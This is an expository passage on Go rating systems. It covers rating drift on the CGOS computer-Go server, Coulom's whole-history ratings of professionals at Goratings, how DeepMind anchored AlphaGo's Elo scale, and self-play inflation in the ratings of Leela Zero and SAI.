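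Coulom put the drift at about 450 points over three years and called the all-time ranking a bit meaningless. Both ratings behind that estimate come from a single fit to all the games, so the drift can't be caused by the forgetting that affects lists updated game by game. Anyone who used the list to measure progress would have underestimated it, since a program that improved by 450 points over those three years would have shown no gain.

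If two accounts are the same player, merging them should in principle make ratings from different eras easier to compare. Coulom asked for a list with CrazyStone-57-TiV renamed as CrazyStone-18.04, and Yamashita produced it the same day.

| Account | Original BayesElo list | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyStone-18.04 | 4065 | 3778 |
| CrazyStone-57-TiV | 3618 | merged into the row above |
| CrazyStone-81b-TiV (newer network) | 4032 | 4051 |
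| Zen-15.7-3c1g | 3999 | 3968 |

Yamashita thought the merger seemed to have fixed the drift for Crazy Stone, with a small effect on other programs. Coulom thought it had fixed nothing, because the old Zen and its contemporaries had barely moved, and he advised leaving the official ratings alone. The figures support Coulom. The old Crazy Stone was 66 points above the old Zen before the merger and 190 points below it afterwards. The fit had moved Crazy Stone to a compromise between two sets of results and barely changed the ratings of other programs from its era.

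### Time losses and games between relatives

Coulom first suspected that strong programs were losing on time to weak ones. A program rated 4000 is 2,200 points above GNU Go and should lose to it about once in 300,000 games. If it loses one game in every 1,000 because its connection fails or a bug stops its clock management, its results against GNU Go match a lead of only 1,200 points. Such bugs did occur, for example in a version of the program Ray that lost games on time when it kept computing during its opponent's turn. Satorian had to turn that feature off.

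Yamashita agreed that time losses did harm, but he thought games between copies of one program at different settings, such as 400 playouts against 800, did more. Leela Zero was playing too often against itself, and more recently so was KataGo. He recalculated the BayesElo list without time losses, and then also without games between related programs. To identify related programs, he sorted the accounts by name into twelve families. One family included both Leela Zero and ELF, so he also dropped games between those two.

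The bot ELFv2 appears on all three lists. It runs a network from Facebook's ELF OpenGo inside Leela Zero, with 800 playouts a move.

| Games included | Number of games | ELFv2 | Highest-rated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 731,369 | 3686 | Katago_40b_s37_4V, 4762 |
| Without time losses | 721,122 | 4005 | black_hole_v7, 5245 |
| Also without same-program games | 592,249 | 3855 | black_hole_v6, 4958 |

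Removing time losses, which made up only 1.4% of the games, raised ELFv2's rating by 319 points. Removing almost 129,000 games between related programs then lowered it by 150 points. A drop would be expected if versions of one program beat each other by wider margins than they beat unrelated programs. Yamashita had expected this second correction to bring the top rating below its original level, but it did not.

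Both kinds of game distort the scale, but they don't explain the drift. In both recalculated lists, the old CrazyStone-18.04 still ranked above the new network that beat it almost every time, an order Coulom called completely wrong.

### The programs that left

Coulom then offered a different explanation. The older Monte Carlo tree search programs had beaten GNU Go easily and lost easily to the neural-network programs, so their games had linked the ratings of the two. By 2021 most of these older programs had disconnected from the server, and the neural-network programs were getting their ratings by playing GNU Go directly.

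Suppose, as an invented example, that an MCTS program beats GNU Go in 97% of games and a neural network beats the MCTS program in 97%. Each margin is worth 604 points, so the network rates about 3008. To earn that rating against GNU Go alone, it would have to win 99.9% of its games. If odd accidents hold it to 99%, the same network rates about 2598. Another contributor to Yamashita's thread, uurtamo, pointed out that a rating can climb only slowly this way, because each further step requires the program to halve its losses to GNU Go. By the Elo formula, a halving is worth about 120 points. He suggested removing GNU Go altogether.

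Yamashita had seen something similar in shogi, Japanese chess, when he computed ratings for professional women. The strongest, Ichiyo Shimizu, had won 65% of 523 games against other women and 18% of 163 games against men. Her rating was 1578 when all the games were counted and 1286 when those against women were left out. Men and women rarely played each other, so any comparison of their ratings depended on the few games between them.

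Coulom divided the CGOS record into the eras of Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between Zen and Leela Zero. The old Crazy Stone's rating may have depended on Zen's, and Zen was gone when Crazy Stone came back. This would explain why merging the two accounts had so little effect, since the old programs' ratings are tied together by all their games against each other and one shared account would do little to shift them. Coulom said he would look for evidence in the data, but he had reported no test of the idea by the end of the discussion.

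### Openings and ladders

David Wu, who develops KataGo, described how one opening sequence can skew the results between two particular programs. Many programs play a sharp corner sequence known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which contains at least five or six large traps that programs trained by self-play have trouble learning. Wu estimated that in some pairings as many as 30% of games might enter it. If the two programs' preferred moves happen to lead into a trap, one of them falls into it each time and starts the game behind. In one game that Yamashita found on the server, Leela Zero made a big mistake at move 34 because it overlooked the reply. Its networks at the time consistently chose that line and made the same mistake.

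According to Wu, adding randomness to the openings helps less than one might expect, because a program can be so strongly biased toward one line of play that random variation seldom changes its course. Results therefore depend partly on the lines that a particular pair of programs tends to follow, and two programs of equal general strength can get quite different results against a third.

Ladders cause a similar problem. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the chase succeeds. Leela Zero and ELF get no information about ladders beyond the board position, while KataGo's network receives the result of a short ladder search. With tens of thousands of playouts, the search corrects most ladder mistakes, and Wu guessed that the rest lower a program's rating by 20 to 50 points. Many CGOS accounts used only 200 or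 800 playouts, and Wu described programs at that level as top professional or better at almost everything except ladders.

Coulom connected a Crazy Stone account that used only 15 playouts a move and ran on a small machine's processor. It twice beat a Leela Zero account that used 400 playouts a move, and both wins came from very similar ladders in the opening. He thought that a blind spot like this in such a strong program probably compresses the ratings, because each unlikely loss to a much weaker opponent greatly reduces the estimated rating gap.

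Wu proposed starting games from many positions taken from professional play, at around move 20, with each pair of programs playing every position once from each side. A similar method is common in computer chess. Yamashita said he would consider a second CGOS that worked this way. Wu thought the openings were the smaller part of the problem and that keeping a variety of programs connected for years mattered more.

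Other contributors questioned the rating model itself. Citing a DeepMind paper, Brian Lee imagined a rock-paper-scissors server with one program that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and two that always play scissors. Rock gets the highest Elo rating because it beats both scissors programs. The paper's remedy is to give duplicates less weight and rate each program against a balanced mixture of programs. Coulom concluded that the Elo model was too wrong for the CGOS data to allow an easy fix, and was inclined to try a rating with several numbers per program.

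### Compression at the top of the live list

Live ratings can also be inaccurate. On the 19×19 board, ELFv2's live rating was 3102, 568 points below its BayesElo rating of 3670. Yamashita corrected this by fixing the bot's live rating at 3670, which made it a second anchor near the top of the list. He also temporarily fixed some other bots at their BayesElo ratings.

He explained the low live ratings with an example. Suppose ELFv2 is alone at the top at 3600, and a KataGo worth 4000 arrives. ELFv2 falls to about 3550 and KataGo settles at 3950. The gap between them is right, but both are 50 points too low, and the same thing happens again with the next strong arrival. At that rate it would take 11 or 12 arrivals to produce a shortfall of 568 points.

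The K-factor and the starting rating explain the drift. When two programs both have a K of 3, the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so their combined rating stays the same. A new program starts at the average rating of the active programs, according to yssaya's *CGOS*, the page where Yamashita publishes the old server code. If the program is much stronger than average, much of the rating it gains has to come from its opponents. Its larger K in its first few hundred games reduces this effect, because it gains more from a win than its opponent loses.

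GNU Go can't replace the missing points. Its rating is fixed at 1800, so points won from it are new to the pool, but a program rated 1,200 points higher gains only 0.003 for each win against it and loses almost 3 for a defeat. An anchor rated that low stabilizes ratings at the bottom of the list but has almost no effect on those at the top.

Fixing ELFv2's rating at 3670 gives the top of the scale a reference point. However, that value comes from the BayesElo list, and in Yamashita's three versions of that list the same bot's rating ranges from 3686 to 4005. This uncertainty carries over into the live ratings of programs rated near ELFv2.

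### The server today

CGOS still runs on Yamashita's website. His code page lists changes to the old server, including a ban file for accounts with too many time losses, and directs readers to a replacement written in Python, with a version dated 6 February 2026. The new code comes from *Computer Go Server* by zakki (2022), whose GitHub account also hosts Ray, the program that Satorian ran. Programs can now send the server their estimated winning chances, the score and the moves they expect, and the game viewer displays them.

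The instructions for the new server include a sample 9×9 session in which GNU Go, rated 1713, beats a version of Ray rated 1658, and their ratings change to 1714 and 1657. The Elo formula with K at 3 gives a change of 1.3 points, and the session shows 3.0 beside each program, so the server appears to use the updating rule that Boon described in 2009. GNU Go's rating changes because nobody has entered it as an anchor there.

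## How does Goratings rate professional players?

Rémi Coulom opened Goratings in July 2015 to rate professional players with whole-history rating (WHR), a method he had published in 2008 and tested on KGS games. The organisers of CGOS could hold GNU Go at a fixed strength, but no professional can serve as a fixed reference, because they all learn, age and eventually retire. Goratings' ratings depend on WHR's assumptions about how players' strength changes and on which games Coulom could obtain.

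### Strength as a random walk

For a single game, Coulom keeps the Elo curve, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. WHR adds a rule for how a player's rating R may change between two dates:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \sim N\left(0,\ |t_2 - t_1|\,w^2\right)$$

The change in a player's rating is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that grows by w² per day. On KGS, a w² of 14 squared Elo points per day gave the best predictions, so the standard deviation of the change is √(14 × 365) ≈ 71 points over a year and about 226 over ten years.

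The method then looks for the rating curves that make the game results and the rating changes between games jointly most probable. With a variance of 14 per day, a rise of 100 points within a month is about 1/150,000 as probable as no change, and only a run of very surprising results can outweigh that. The same rise spread over two years is 0.6 times as probable as no change, so modest evidence is enough.

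Coulom's program computes a rating only for the days on which a player had a game, because it can interpolate the curve between them. It adjusts each player's whole curve in turn, holding the opponents' curves fixed, and repeats the cycle until the ratings converge. For the KGS record of 10.8 million games and 213,426 players, 200 cycles took about seven minutes on a 2008 desktop processor.

In the 2008 paper, each player's curve starts with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an imaginary player rated zero. This prior does the same job as the one in BayesElo and also sets the zero point for the whole list.

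### What the KGS test measured

Coulom tuned each method on 726,648 games, then tested it on later ones. WHR predicted 55.79% of the winners. The next-best method, at 55.70%, was a simpler one that fits all games together but gives old ones less weight. TrueSkill and Glicko, two refinements of game-by-game Elo, reached 55.54% and 55.52%. A difference of 0.091 percentage points was enough for 95% confidence, so WHR's lead over the next-best method was barely significant at that level.

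BayesElo, which assumes that players' strength stays constant, also beat the game-by-game methods. Coulom found this surprising because the server had many beginners, and suggested that experienced players outnumbered them. He acknowledged that Whole-History Rating ignores handicaps and komi, handles outliers poorly, and doesn't allow for beginners improving faster than experts. In a forum discussion of the method, the user pwaldron added that the test used only online games, and that strong newcomers would need time to climb from the common starting point.

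The prediction rate counts how often the higher-rated player won. It can't show whether the gaps between Goratings numbers are the right size, because doubling every gap would leave it unchanged. When a user asked whether players with a 70% predicted chance really win 70% of the time, Coulom answered that he tries to optimise how often the winner had the better rating beforehand. The fitting does penalise wrong spacing, so the gaps are not arbitrary, but he had not published a check of them on professionals.

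In the site's launch thread, a user made a small check of the ratings by applying the Elo formula to two leading Japanese players, Iyama Yuta (2472) and Yamashita Keigo (2368). The formula gave Iyama a 64.5% chance of beating Yamashita. He had actually won 61% of their career games (28–18) and 69% of those since 2012 (25–11).

### The games Goratings uses

Coulom announced Goratings on the forum Life in 19x19, where he posts as Rémi (2015). All the site's games come from Go4Go, a database run by another forum user, macelee. Go4Go collects full move records, so it usually leaves out results with no surviving record. Macelee said the database covered nearly all major tournaments from the main stage onwards but few preliminaries, and he thought the top players' ratings should be quite accurate. Another user doubted this because a top player's rating also depends on how accurate the opponents'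 ratings are.

The Chinese professional ratings for September 2014 to June 2015 drew on 3,150 games, while Go4Go's weekly service supplied only about 2,200 for all countries together. macelee said that he added many more to the database later. Of the 3,150 games, 460 were against Korean players and only 62 against Japanese players.

Japanese players had so few games against the rest of the world that Iyama became the usual test case. In *Best players by Elo in go4go database*, the user emeraldemon applied ordinary game-by-game Elo to the same data, starting everyone at 2400, and found Iyama first in the world. Coulom replied that such methods work badly when Japanese players mostly play each other, and that WHR works very well for groups that rarely interact. When Goratings launched, it ranked Iyama 14th, but by 9 November 2015, after 20 straight wins, mostly at home, Iyama had risen to third.

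Macelee objected that Iyama had scored only 12–21 against the rest of the top twenty and had never played six of them. Another user then listed those 33 games with both players' Goratings ratings at the time. Under the Elo formula, the ratings predict about 15 wins, and the difference of three is within the range of ordinary luck. For the 18 games from 2011 on, they predict 8.7 wins, and he won 9. His results against the best players therefore don't contradict his rating, though this is a weak check because WHR had already used the same games to compute the ratings.

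Players with few games are a worse problem. An Jungki appeared 16th on the launch list based on three games, and Coulom said he would start ordering players by the lower end of their margin of error. longshanks, in *Fan Hui*, quoted a newspaper report that Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015, had risen from 600th to 300th in the world in three months of training against AlphaGo. Another contributor called the jump meaningless and pointed out that Goratings had since put him at 521. A third proposed trusting a rating only after a dozen games against Asian professionals, including either some wins or many losses to the weaker ones, because a player whose only games are losses to the very best could be almost any strength.

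### When the zero moved

When Goratings launched, its top player, Park Junghwan of South Korea, was rated 2680. The AlphaGo paper, submitted that November, gives Fan Hui a Goratings rating of 2908, which DeepMind used as the fixed point of its own scale. The two ratings can't be compared directly, because Fan Hui was ranked in the hundreds and can't have been 228 points above the world's best player.

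The whole Goratings scale rose by roughly 1,000 points at some point between 4 August and 17 November 2015. Iyama was rated 2540 on 16 July and 2472 on 4 August, but when a user copied out his record on 17 November, Goratings gave him 3502 for a game played the previous March. On the launch scale, Fan Hui's 2908 would have been about 1900.

The reason for the shift cannot be established. On 16 August, Rémi (2015) described a "weak prior rating" of 2000 for newcomers, and changing that figure to 3000 would produce a shift of the right size. But this explanation is a guess, and his posts in the same thread over the following three months don't mention any change. The shift altered no predictions, because it left the rating differences between players essentially unchanged. But it means 2000 should not be taken as the newcomers' level in any Goratings figure from November 2015 or later.

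Old ratings have continued to shift by smaller amounts, because each recalculation uses new games to revise them. In June 2019 a contributor to the thread *Shin Jinseo* (2019) noticed that Shin, a 19-year-old Korean, had reached 3681, the highest rating anyone had held, and that neither Ke Jie nor Park had passed 3665. Goratings now lists Shin at 3760 for February of that year and Ke Jie at 3721 for May. The thread also records that the same contributor saw Shin pass 3700 around 22 July 2019, and that within two weeks the site had moved the date back to 22 May. A Goratings figure should therefore be cited with both the date it describes and the date it was looked up.

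### Comparing professionals across decades

When asked in 2015 why the rating of the world's number one kept rising over the years, Coulom gave a reason unrelated to skill. The model assumes that players on average make no progress, and each newcomer starts with the same weak prior. Go4Go has far more games from recent years, so if it now includes more weak players than it does for the 1980s, the top ratings will rise.

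Suppose a list contains twenty equally strong professionals, all rated 2000. Twenty weaker players join, and their results put them 400 points behind. The prior pulls every player toward 2000 with equal force, so the newcomers end up at 1800 and the original twenty rise to 2200 without having become any stronger.

By contrast, general progress can leave the ratings unchanged. If every professional became 100 points stronger over twenty years, they would still beat each other as often as before, and the ratings would stay flat. Coulom concluded that comparing today's ratings with past ones is "not very meaningful" without a fixed-strength player, such as a machine, in both periods, and no such machine was playing professionals in 1990.

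Gaps in the older data also distort the early ratings. Goratings had 11 games from 1990 for Lee Changho, the Korean who dominated the 1990s, and he had won 6 of them. The historian John Fairbairn gave his full record that year as 78–12. Coulom supposed that the missing games were against weaker opponents, which would narrow the discrepancy but not remove it, and macelee agreed that Go4Go probably underrated Lee. The January 2000 list ranked Hyeon Mi-chin eighth in the world based on 7 games between 1997 and 2001, of which she had won 6. Fairbairn's database showed her winning 1 of 4 games in 1999 and 2 of 10 before that.

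Two of those seven games came before the date on the list. Fairbairn thought that a list dated January 2000 should use no games played later. Coulom replied that WHR is more accurate than game-by-game methods because it uses later games, and most of the thread came to agree with him. To guess the result of a game from 1823 whose result is unknown, for example, one would want to look at games from 1824 too. The drawback is that WHR spreads a real, sudden improvement backwards over earlier months.

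New data can also change past rankings. In 2015, the list showed only Japanese players in the top three for the years before 1988. By January 2017, macelee had added thousands of Korean games from the late 1980s and 1990s, and the list showed the Korean player Cho Hunhyun first reaching number one in 1984.

Rating gaps between players in the same year are safer to compare than the ratings themselves, because a shift in the scale's zero point moves both players' ratings equally. In the 2015 calculation, Lee Changho was 156 points ahead of the second player in January 1996, so he would be expected to win about 71% of games between them. This estimate still depends on how well the data cover 1996.

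### Programs on a list of humans

AlphaGo entered Goratings like any other player, through game records in Go4Go. Coulom calculates ratings for players who have won every game, but doesn't show them because they are likely to be very inaccurate. Under that rule, AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui would not have been enough to list it. It became eligible when it lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016.

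With the prior from the 2008 paper, a rating based on few games can change a lot after one more. Suppose a player has won all five games against opponents who share one well-established rating, far above that of the imaginary starting player. The prior's imaginary loss then counts as almost one full loss, and the best fit gives the player a 4 in 5 chance of beating these opponents, a lead of 241 points. Winning a sixth game would raise the lead to 280 and losing it would cut the lead to 120, a difference of 160 points. For a player with 40 wins in 50 games, the next game would make a difference of only about 20 points.

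Programs also violate WHR's assumption that a player's strength changes as a random walk. DeepMind trained stronger networks in the five months between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, but with the KGS setting, the typical change under WHR over that time is only about 47 points. The fit therefore treats the two versions as nearly the same player, and their ratings are a compromise between the two sets of results.

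During 2016 Goratings listed AlphaGo among the humans, so Iyama was at one point fourth on the list but third among humans. In January 2017, after a new version of AlphaGo had appeared online under the name Master, one user asked Go4Go to include its games, while another wanted a separate list for programs. Coulom said he would probably remove the programs because his model didn't fit the way their strength changes, and AlphaGo and DeepZenGo (a version of Zen) then disappeared from the list. He saw no prospect of a model that could rate both humans and programs, since "each new version should be considered a different player".

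Go4Go kept adding games by programs, and Coulom needed a way to filter them out, so Macelee marked the programs with a C in the field of his data that otherwise held M or F for a player's sex.

### Current ratings and other lists

As of January 2026, Goratings lists Shin Jinseo's rating for July 2025 as 3871. Li Qincheng and Park Junghwan, both in the top four of the launch list, are still playing at a high level, with ratings of 3671 in April 2025 and 3657 in March 2025. Shin's 200-point lead over Li implies that he would win about 76% of their games. Lee Changho, in his late forties, was rated 3272 in September 2023.

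Other people rate the same professionals with different methods and data. A Japanese site by someone known only as mamumamu0413 uses Glicko-2, a successor to Glicko that also estimates each rating's uncertainty. According to the forum thread *Mamumamu0413's best rating site ever?*, the site had reliable ratings for 926 professionals in October 2014, and its separate list for Japan used only domestic tournaments and gave the same players slightly different ratings. The table compares the site with Goratings and emeraldemon's Elo list around the middle of 2015.

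| Player | Goratings, 16 July 2015 | mamumamu0413, July 2015 | emeraldemon's Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Junghwan | 1st, 2680 | 1st, 10.547 | 3rd, 2755 |
| Ke Jie | 2nd, 2665 | 2nd, 10.379 | 2nd, 2766 |
| Tuo Jiaxi | 6th, 2611 | 5th, 10.160 | 6th, 2719 |
| Lee Sedol | 7th, 2590 | 6th, 10.153 | 5th, 2722 |
| Iyama Yuta | 14th, 2540 | 24th, 9.650 | 1st, 2789 |

The lists largely agree about the Korean and Chinese players, who meet often. Iyama's place ranges from 1st to 24th.

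*Chinese Professional Ratings for January 2015* (ez4u, 2015) reports that China's official list of its own professionals ranked Shi Yue first, as it had since May 2014, with a 34-point lead over Ke Jie. Six months later, Shi was third on the mamumamu0413 list and outside the top 14 at Goratings. Goratings revises old ratings when new games come in, but the Chinese list does not, so a Chinese rating quoted in 2015 can still be looked up. South Korea's best-known list, by the statistician Bae Taeil, uses a variant of Elo and covers the top 100.

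## How was AlphaGo's Elo scale built?

DeepMind took one rating from Goratings, Fan Hui's 2908 in November 2015, and calculated the rest from game results. AlphaGo and other Go programs played an internal tournament, and AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui linked the results to the human ratings. For AlphaGo Zero in 2017, DeepMind extended the scale to 5185, with only five more games against a human to anchor it.

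### The 2016 tournament

Silver and colleagues gave each program at most 5 seconds a move, scored the games under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5, and fitted the results with BayesElo. Every program except the distributed version of AlphaGo ran on its own machine. The machines were identical, but each program used only the hardware it supported, so only AlphaGo used the eight graphics processors.

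Three programs also entered a second time, receiving four handicap stones against every opponent, and BayesElo rated these entries as separate players. White kept the 7.5 points of komi, so the four stones amounted to three free moves.

| Player | Highest KGS rank | Processors | Graphics processors | Rating | Rating with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | 5 kyu | 1 | | 431 | |
| Fuego | | 16 | | 1148 | |
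| Pachi | 2 dan | 16 | | 1298 | 1756 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 8 | | 1888 | 2413 |
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 32 | | 1929 | 2526 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | | 48 | 8 | 2890 | |
| Fan Hui | | | | 2908 (fixed) | |
| AlphaGo, distributed | | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | |

The win-probability formula in the AlphaGo paper has a mistake. It uses powers of e, which would give a player with a 230-point lead a 64% chance of winning. The paper gives 79%, which is right for powers of 10, so the ratings are ordinary Elo points. DeepMind equated a 230-point lead with roughly one amateur dan on KGS.

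AlphaGo's rating depended heavily on hardware. In a separate test at 2 seconds a move, the single-machine version was rated 2181 with one graphics processor, 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. The 709-point gain from one processor to eight exceeds the 597 points Crazy Stone gained from its four handicap stones.

### Rating a program that almost never lost

Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games against other programs. Converted directly to Elo, that record gives a lead of 1,078 points. A second loss would have cut the lead by about 120 points, to 957.

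A steadier estimate requires opponents that sometimes beat AlphaGo and sometimes lose to weaker programs. The handicapped entries were such opponents, as were versions of AlphaGo with parts switched off. One version had no value network, and another had no rollouts, the quick simulated games that AlphaGo plays through to the end.

| Version of AlphaGo, one machine | Rating | Wins against Crazy Stone | Wins against Crazy Stone with four stones | Full AlphaGo's wins against it |
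|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2890 | 100% | 77% | |
| No value network | 2416 | 98% | 53% | 95% |
| No rollouts | 2177 | 74% | 12% | 99% |
| No policy network | 2077 | 80% | 15% | 100% |

The win rates in this table imply Elo gaps that do not add up, although the Elo model assumes they do. Full AlphaGo beat the version without a value network in 95% of games, a lead of 511 points, and that version beat the handicapped Crazy Stone in 53%, a lead of 21. Full AlphaGo should therefore lead the handicapped Crazy Stone by 532 points, but it won 77% of their games, which implies a lead of only 210. BayesElo gave a gap of 364 points, which corresponds to an 89% win rate for AlphaGo, above the 95% confidence interval of 69% to 84% for the actual result. Full AlphaGo's lead over Zen with four stones is similarly inconsistent, at 634 points when calculated indirectly and 315 from their own games.

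AlphaGo may have beaten its close relatives by wider margins than it beat unrelated programs of the same strength. The handicap may also have contributed. DeepMind trained the value network on games that began from an empty board, so the full program may have misjudged positions in games that began with four extra black stones.

Games between versions of the same program don't always exaggerate differences in strength, though. In even games against Crazy Stone, the version without a value network won 98% and the version without rollouts won 74%, a gap of 494 Elo points. When the two played each other, the first won only 61%, a gap of 78 points.

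### Ten games against Fan Hui

To compare the programs with a person, DeepMind added the ten games that distributed AlphaGo played against Fan Hui between 5 and 9 October 2015, and fixed his rating at 2908. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. It won three of the five informal games, which had only the overtime periods. Only the formal games decided the match, but all ten count equally in the ratings. DeepMind ignored the time limits and treated AlphaGo with an hour on its clock as the same player as AlphaGo with 5 seconds a move.

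Fan Hui played only distributed AlphaGo in the tournament, so his games determine only the gap between their ratings. A different score would have moved the rest of the list up or down. Converted directly to Elo, AlphaGo's eight wins to two give it a lead of 241 points. The published lead is 232, probably because BayesElo's prior pulls ratings together slightly.

| Games counted | AlphaGo's score | Lead over Fan Hui | Distributed AlphaGo | GNU Go |
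|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, as played | 8–2 | 241 | 3149 | 440 |
| All ten, if Fan Hui had won one | 9–1 | 382 | 3290 | 581 |
| All ten, if Fan Hui had won three | 7–3 | 147 | 3055 | 346 |
| Informal games only | 3–2 | 70 | 2978 | 269 |
| Formal games only | 5–0 | No finite value | | |

If Fan Hui had won one more or one fewer game, every program's rating would shift by about 90 to 140 points. DeepMind's method for its other confidence intervals puts the win rate for 8 wins in 10 games between 48% and 95%, which corresponds to a range from a 14-point deficit to a 527-point lead. GNU Go stays 2,709 points below distributed AlphaGo in every row.

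The Goratings scale rose by roughly 1,000 points during 2015, which also raised DeepMind's ratings. If DeepMind had used a Goratings figure from July 2015, GNU Go's rating would have been about −570.

### The 2017 scale

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, ran a new tournament between four versions of AlphaGo at 5 seconds a move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's neural network without search, which played the move to which it gave the highest probability.

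| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

DeepMind carried over the ratings of GNU Go, Pachi, Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Fan from the 2016 tournament. AlphaGo Fan, the distributed program from that year, is rated 4 points higher in the later paper than in the earlier one. The new fit also included AlphaGo Fan's match against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol. According to the Methods section, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias" without these games against humans.

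The human games can't have affected the scale as much as that sentence implies. AlphaGo Fan's rating was already fixed, so Fan Hui's results couldn't change it. Lee Sedol's results could matter only if DeepMind fixed his rating too, because a player with a free rating who meets just one opponent gets whatever rating fits those results and has almost no effect on anyone else's. The paper gives no rating for Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee, rated 3739, beat him 4–1, which corresponds to a lead of 241 points and would put him at about 3500. If he had won one more of the five games, the lead would have been 70 points.

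The ratings above AlphaGo Lee's aren't based on games against humans. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but DeepMind doesn't list those games among the ones it added, and a record without a loss wouldn't give a finite Elo rating anyway.

The tournament also had no player rated between AlphaGo Lee and Master, which are 1,119 points apart. With that gap, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630. The estimate must therefore depend on very few wins or, if there were none, on BayesElo's prior, which tends to make such gaps too small. So the ratings at the top of this scale could be too high or too low.

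The gap between Master and Zero is better supported. Zero won a separate 100-game match 89–11, with two hours for each player. That score corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, compared with 327 in the 5-second ratings.

Researchers still quote AlphaGo's Elo ratings beside human ratings. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) compares AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 with 3600 to 3800 for top professionals. If these ratings are taken literally, a professional rated 3800 would beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 2,900 games, but this prediction is based entirely on games between versions of AlphaGo. The same paper gives a rating of about 2200 for the original AlphaGo without tree search, but the policy network alone had a rating of 1517 in the 2016 tournament.

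### How self-play inflates ratings

Self-play inflation is clearer in Leela Zero's ratings, because its scale had no outside anchor. Its developers set random play at zero, then added each new network's gain over the previous one. In *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, the forum user chut wondered how AlphaGo Master could be rated about 4700 when Leela Zero had already reached 12000.

The scale was built partly through the rule for accepting new networks. In AlphaGo Zero's training, each new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. Leela Zero used much the same test. A new network that is 10 points stronger than the current best should win 51.4% of the games, and it will reach 55% about one time in twelve. If it does, its rating goes up by at least 35 points, the difference that corresponds to a 55% score. If it scores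 53%, the developers discard it and the scale doesn't change.

The ratings therefore include lucky results but not unlucky ones. Each later rating starts from the inflated one, so the excess remains. A contributor called jlt calculated in chut's thread that a network with no advantage passes about one test in 39. Ten such promotions would add at least 350 points without any improvement in play.

Training is a cause as well as luck, because each network learns from games that its recent predecessors played and can become good at punishing their particular mistakes. Another contributor, Bill Spight, argued that successive versions may share weaknesses that none of them exploits but a different program does.

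ELF OpenGo provided a way to measure the inflation. Its first public network, ELF v0, never changed, and Leela Zero's developers repeatedly tested new networks against it. After each test, they estimated ELF's rating from Leela Zero's rating and the score. A contributor called Uberdude collected the results from the summer of 2018.

| Date | Leela Zero network | Its rating | ELF's wins | ELF's estimated rating |
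|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | About 130 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 141 | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 29 July | 157 | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| 30 July | 159 | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 172 | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

ELF's rating rose 1,184 points in sixteen weeks, although the program did not change. Leela Zero's rating rose 1,506 points over the same period, so it gained only 322 points on ELF, about a fifth of the official figure. Uberdude had used the results up to the end of July to estimate fivefold inflation.

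Network 159 had a higher official rating than network 157 but did about 67 points worse against ELF. Between networks 157 and 172, the official rating rose by 430 points, while ELF's lead shrank by only 22. Even those 22 points may slightly overstate Leela Zero's improvement, since its training data included some games that ELF's networks had played.

### Rating networks against more opponents

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports the same problem in runs of Leela Zero on a 7×7 board. SAI is a modified Leela Zero that can estimate its winning chances at any komi. In the 7×7 runs, each round of training produced a network that clearly beat the last one, and this continued long after the style of play had stopped changing. Networks from different rounds formed cycles of three or more in which each regularly beat the next, sometimes by very wide margins. The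 SAI team thought this was mainly a peculiarity of the tiny board, and noted that Leela Zero did gain real strength on the full board despite its inflated ratings.

In *SAI* (2019), Morandin, Amato and colleagues dropped the promotion test from their first 9×9 run, so each newly trained network replaced the last one. Instead of a chain of matches, each network played others from 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations before and after it. One network in four also played a panel of 16, and one in three played its counterpart from a second training run. They fitted ratings to about 13,000 pairings among roughly 1,000 networks, with random play set at zero. They still thought the ratings of the last networks looked inflated, possibly because those networks had mostly played weaker ones.

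David Wu used a similar method to compare KataGo with Leela Zero in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). He took roughly every fifth Leela Zero network and had each pair fewer than 35 versions apart play about 45 games. His final ratings used about 21,000 games.

A later experiment from the SAI project shows how much outside opponents can change a rating. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes Leela Zero Score, a 9×9 program trained to win by as many points as possible. Promotion matches alone gave its best network a rating of 4720, and adding results against SAI networks lowered it to roughly 2950. Carlo Metta, a strong amateur, beat the network 14–1, so its 4720 is clearly not on the same scale as AlphaGo Lee's 3739.

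The preliminary results against four SAI networks can also be used to check SAI's ratings. If the SAI scale were correct, the results against each network would give Leela Zero Score about the same rating.

| SAI opponent's rating | Leela Zero Score's wins | Implied rating of Leela Zero Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 98.5% | 2727 |
| 2500 | 92.5% | 2936 |
| 3000 | 48% | 2986 |
| 3500 | 15.5% | 3205 |

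The implied rating climbs by almost 480 points as the opponents get stronger. The four opponents span 1,500 points on SAI's scale but only about 1,020 in their results against this outsider. SAI's ratings may therefore be stretched by nearly half, even though the team matched each network against many others. The estimate is rough because, at a win rate as high as 98.5%, a few games can change it a lot.

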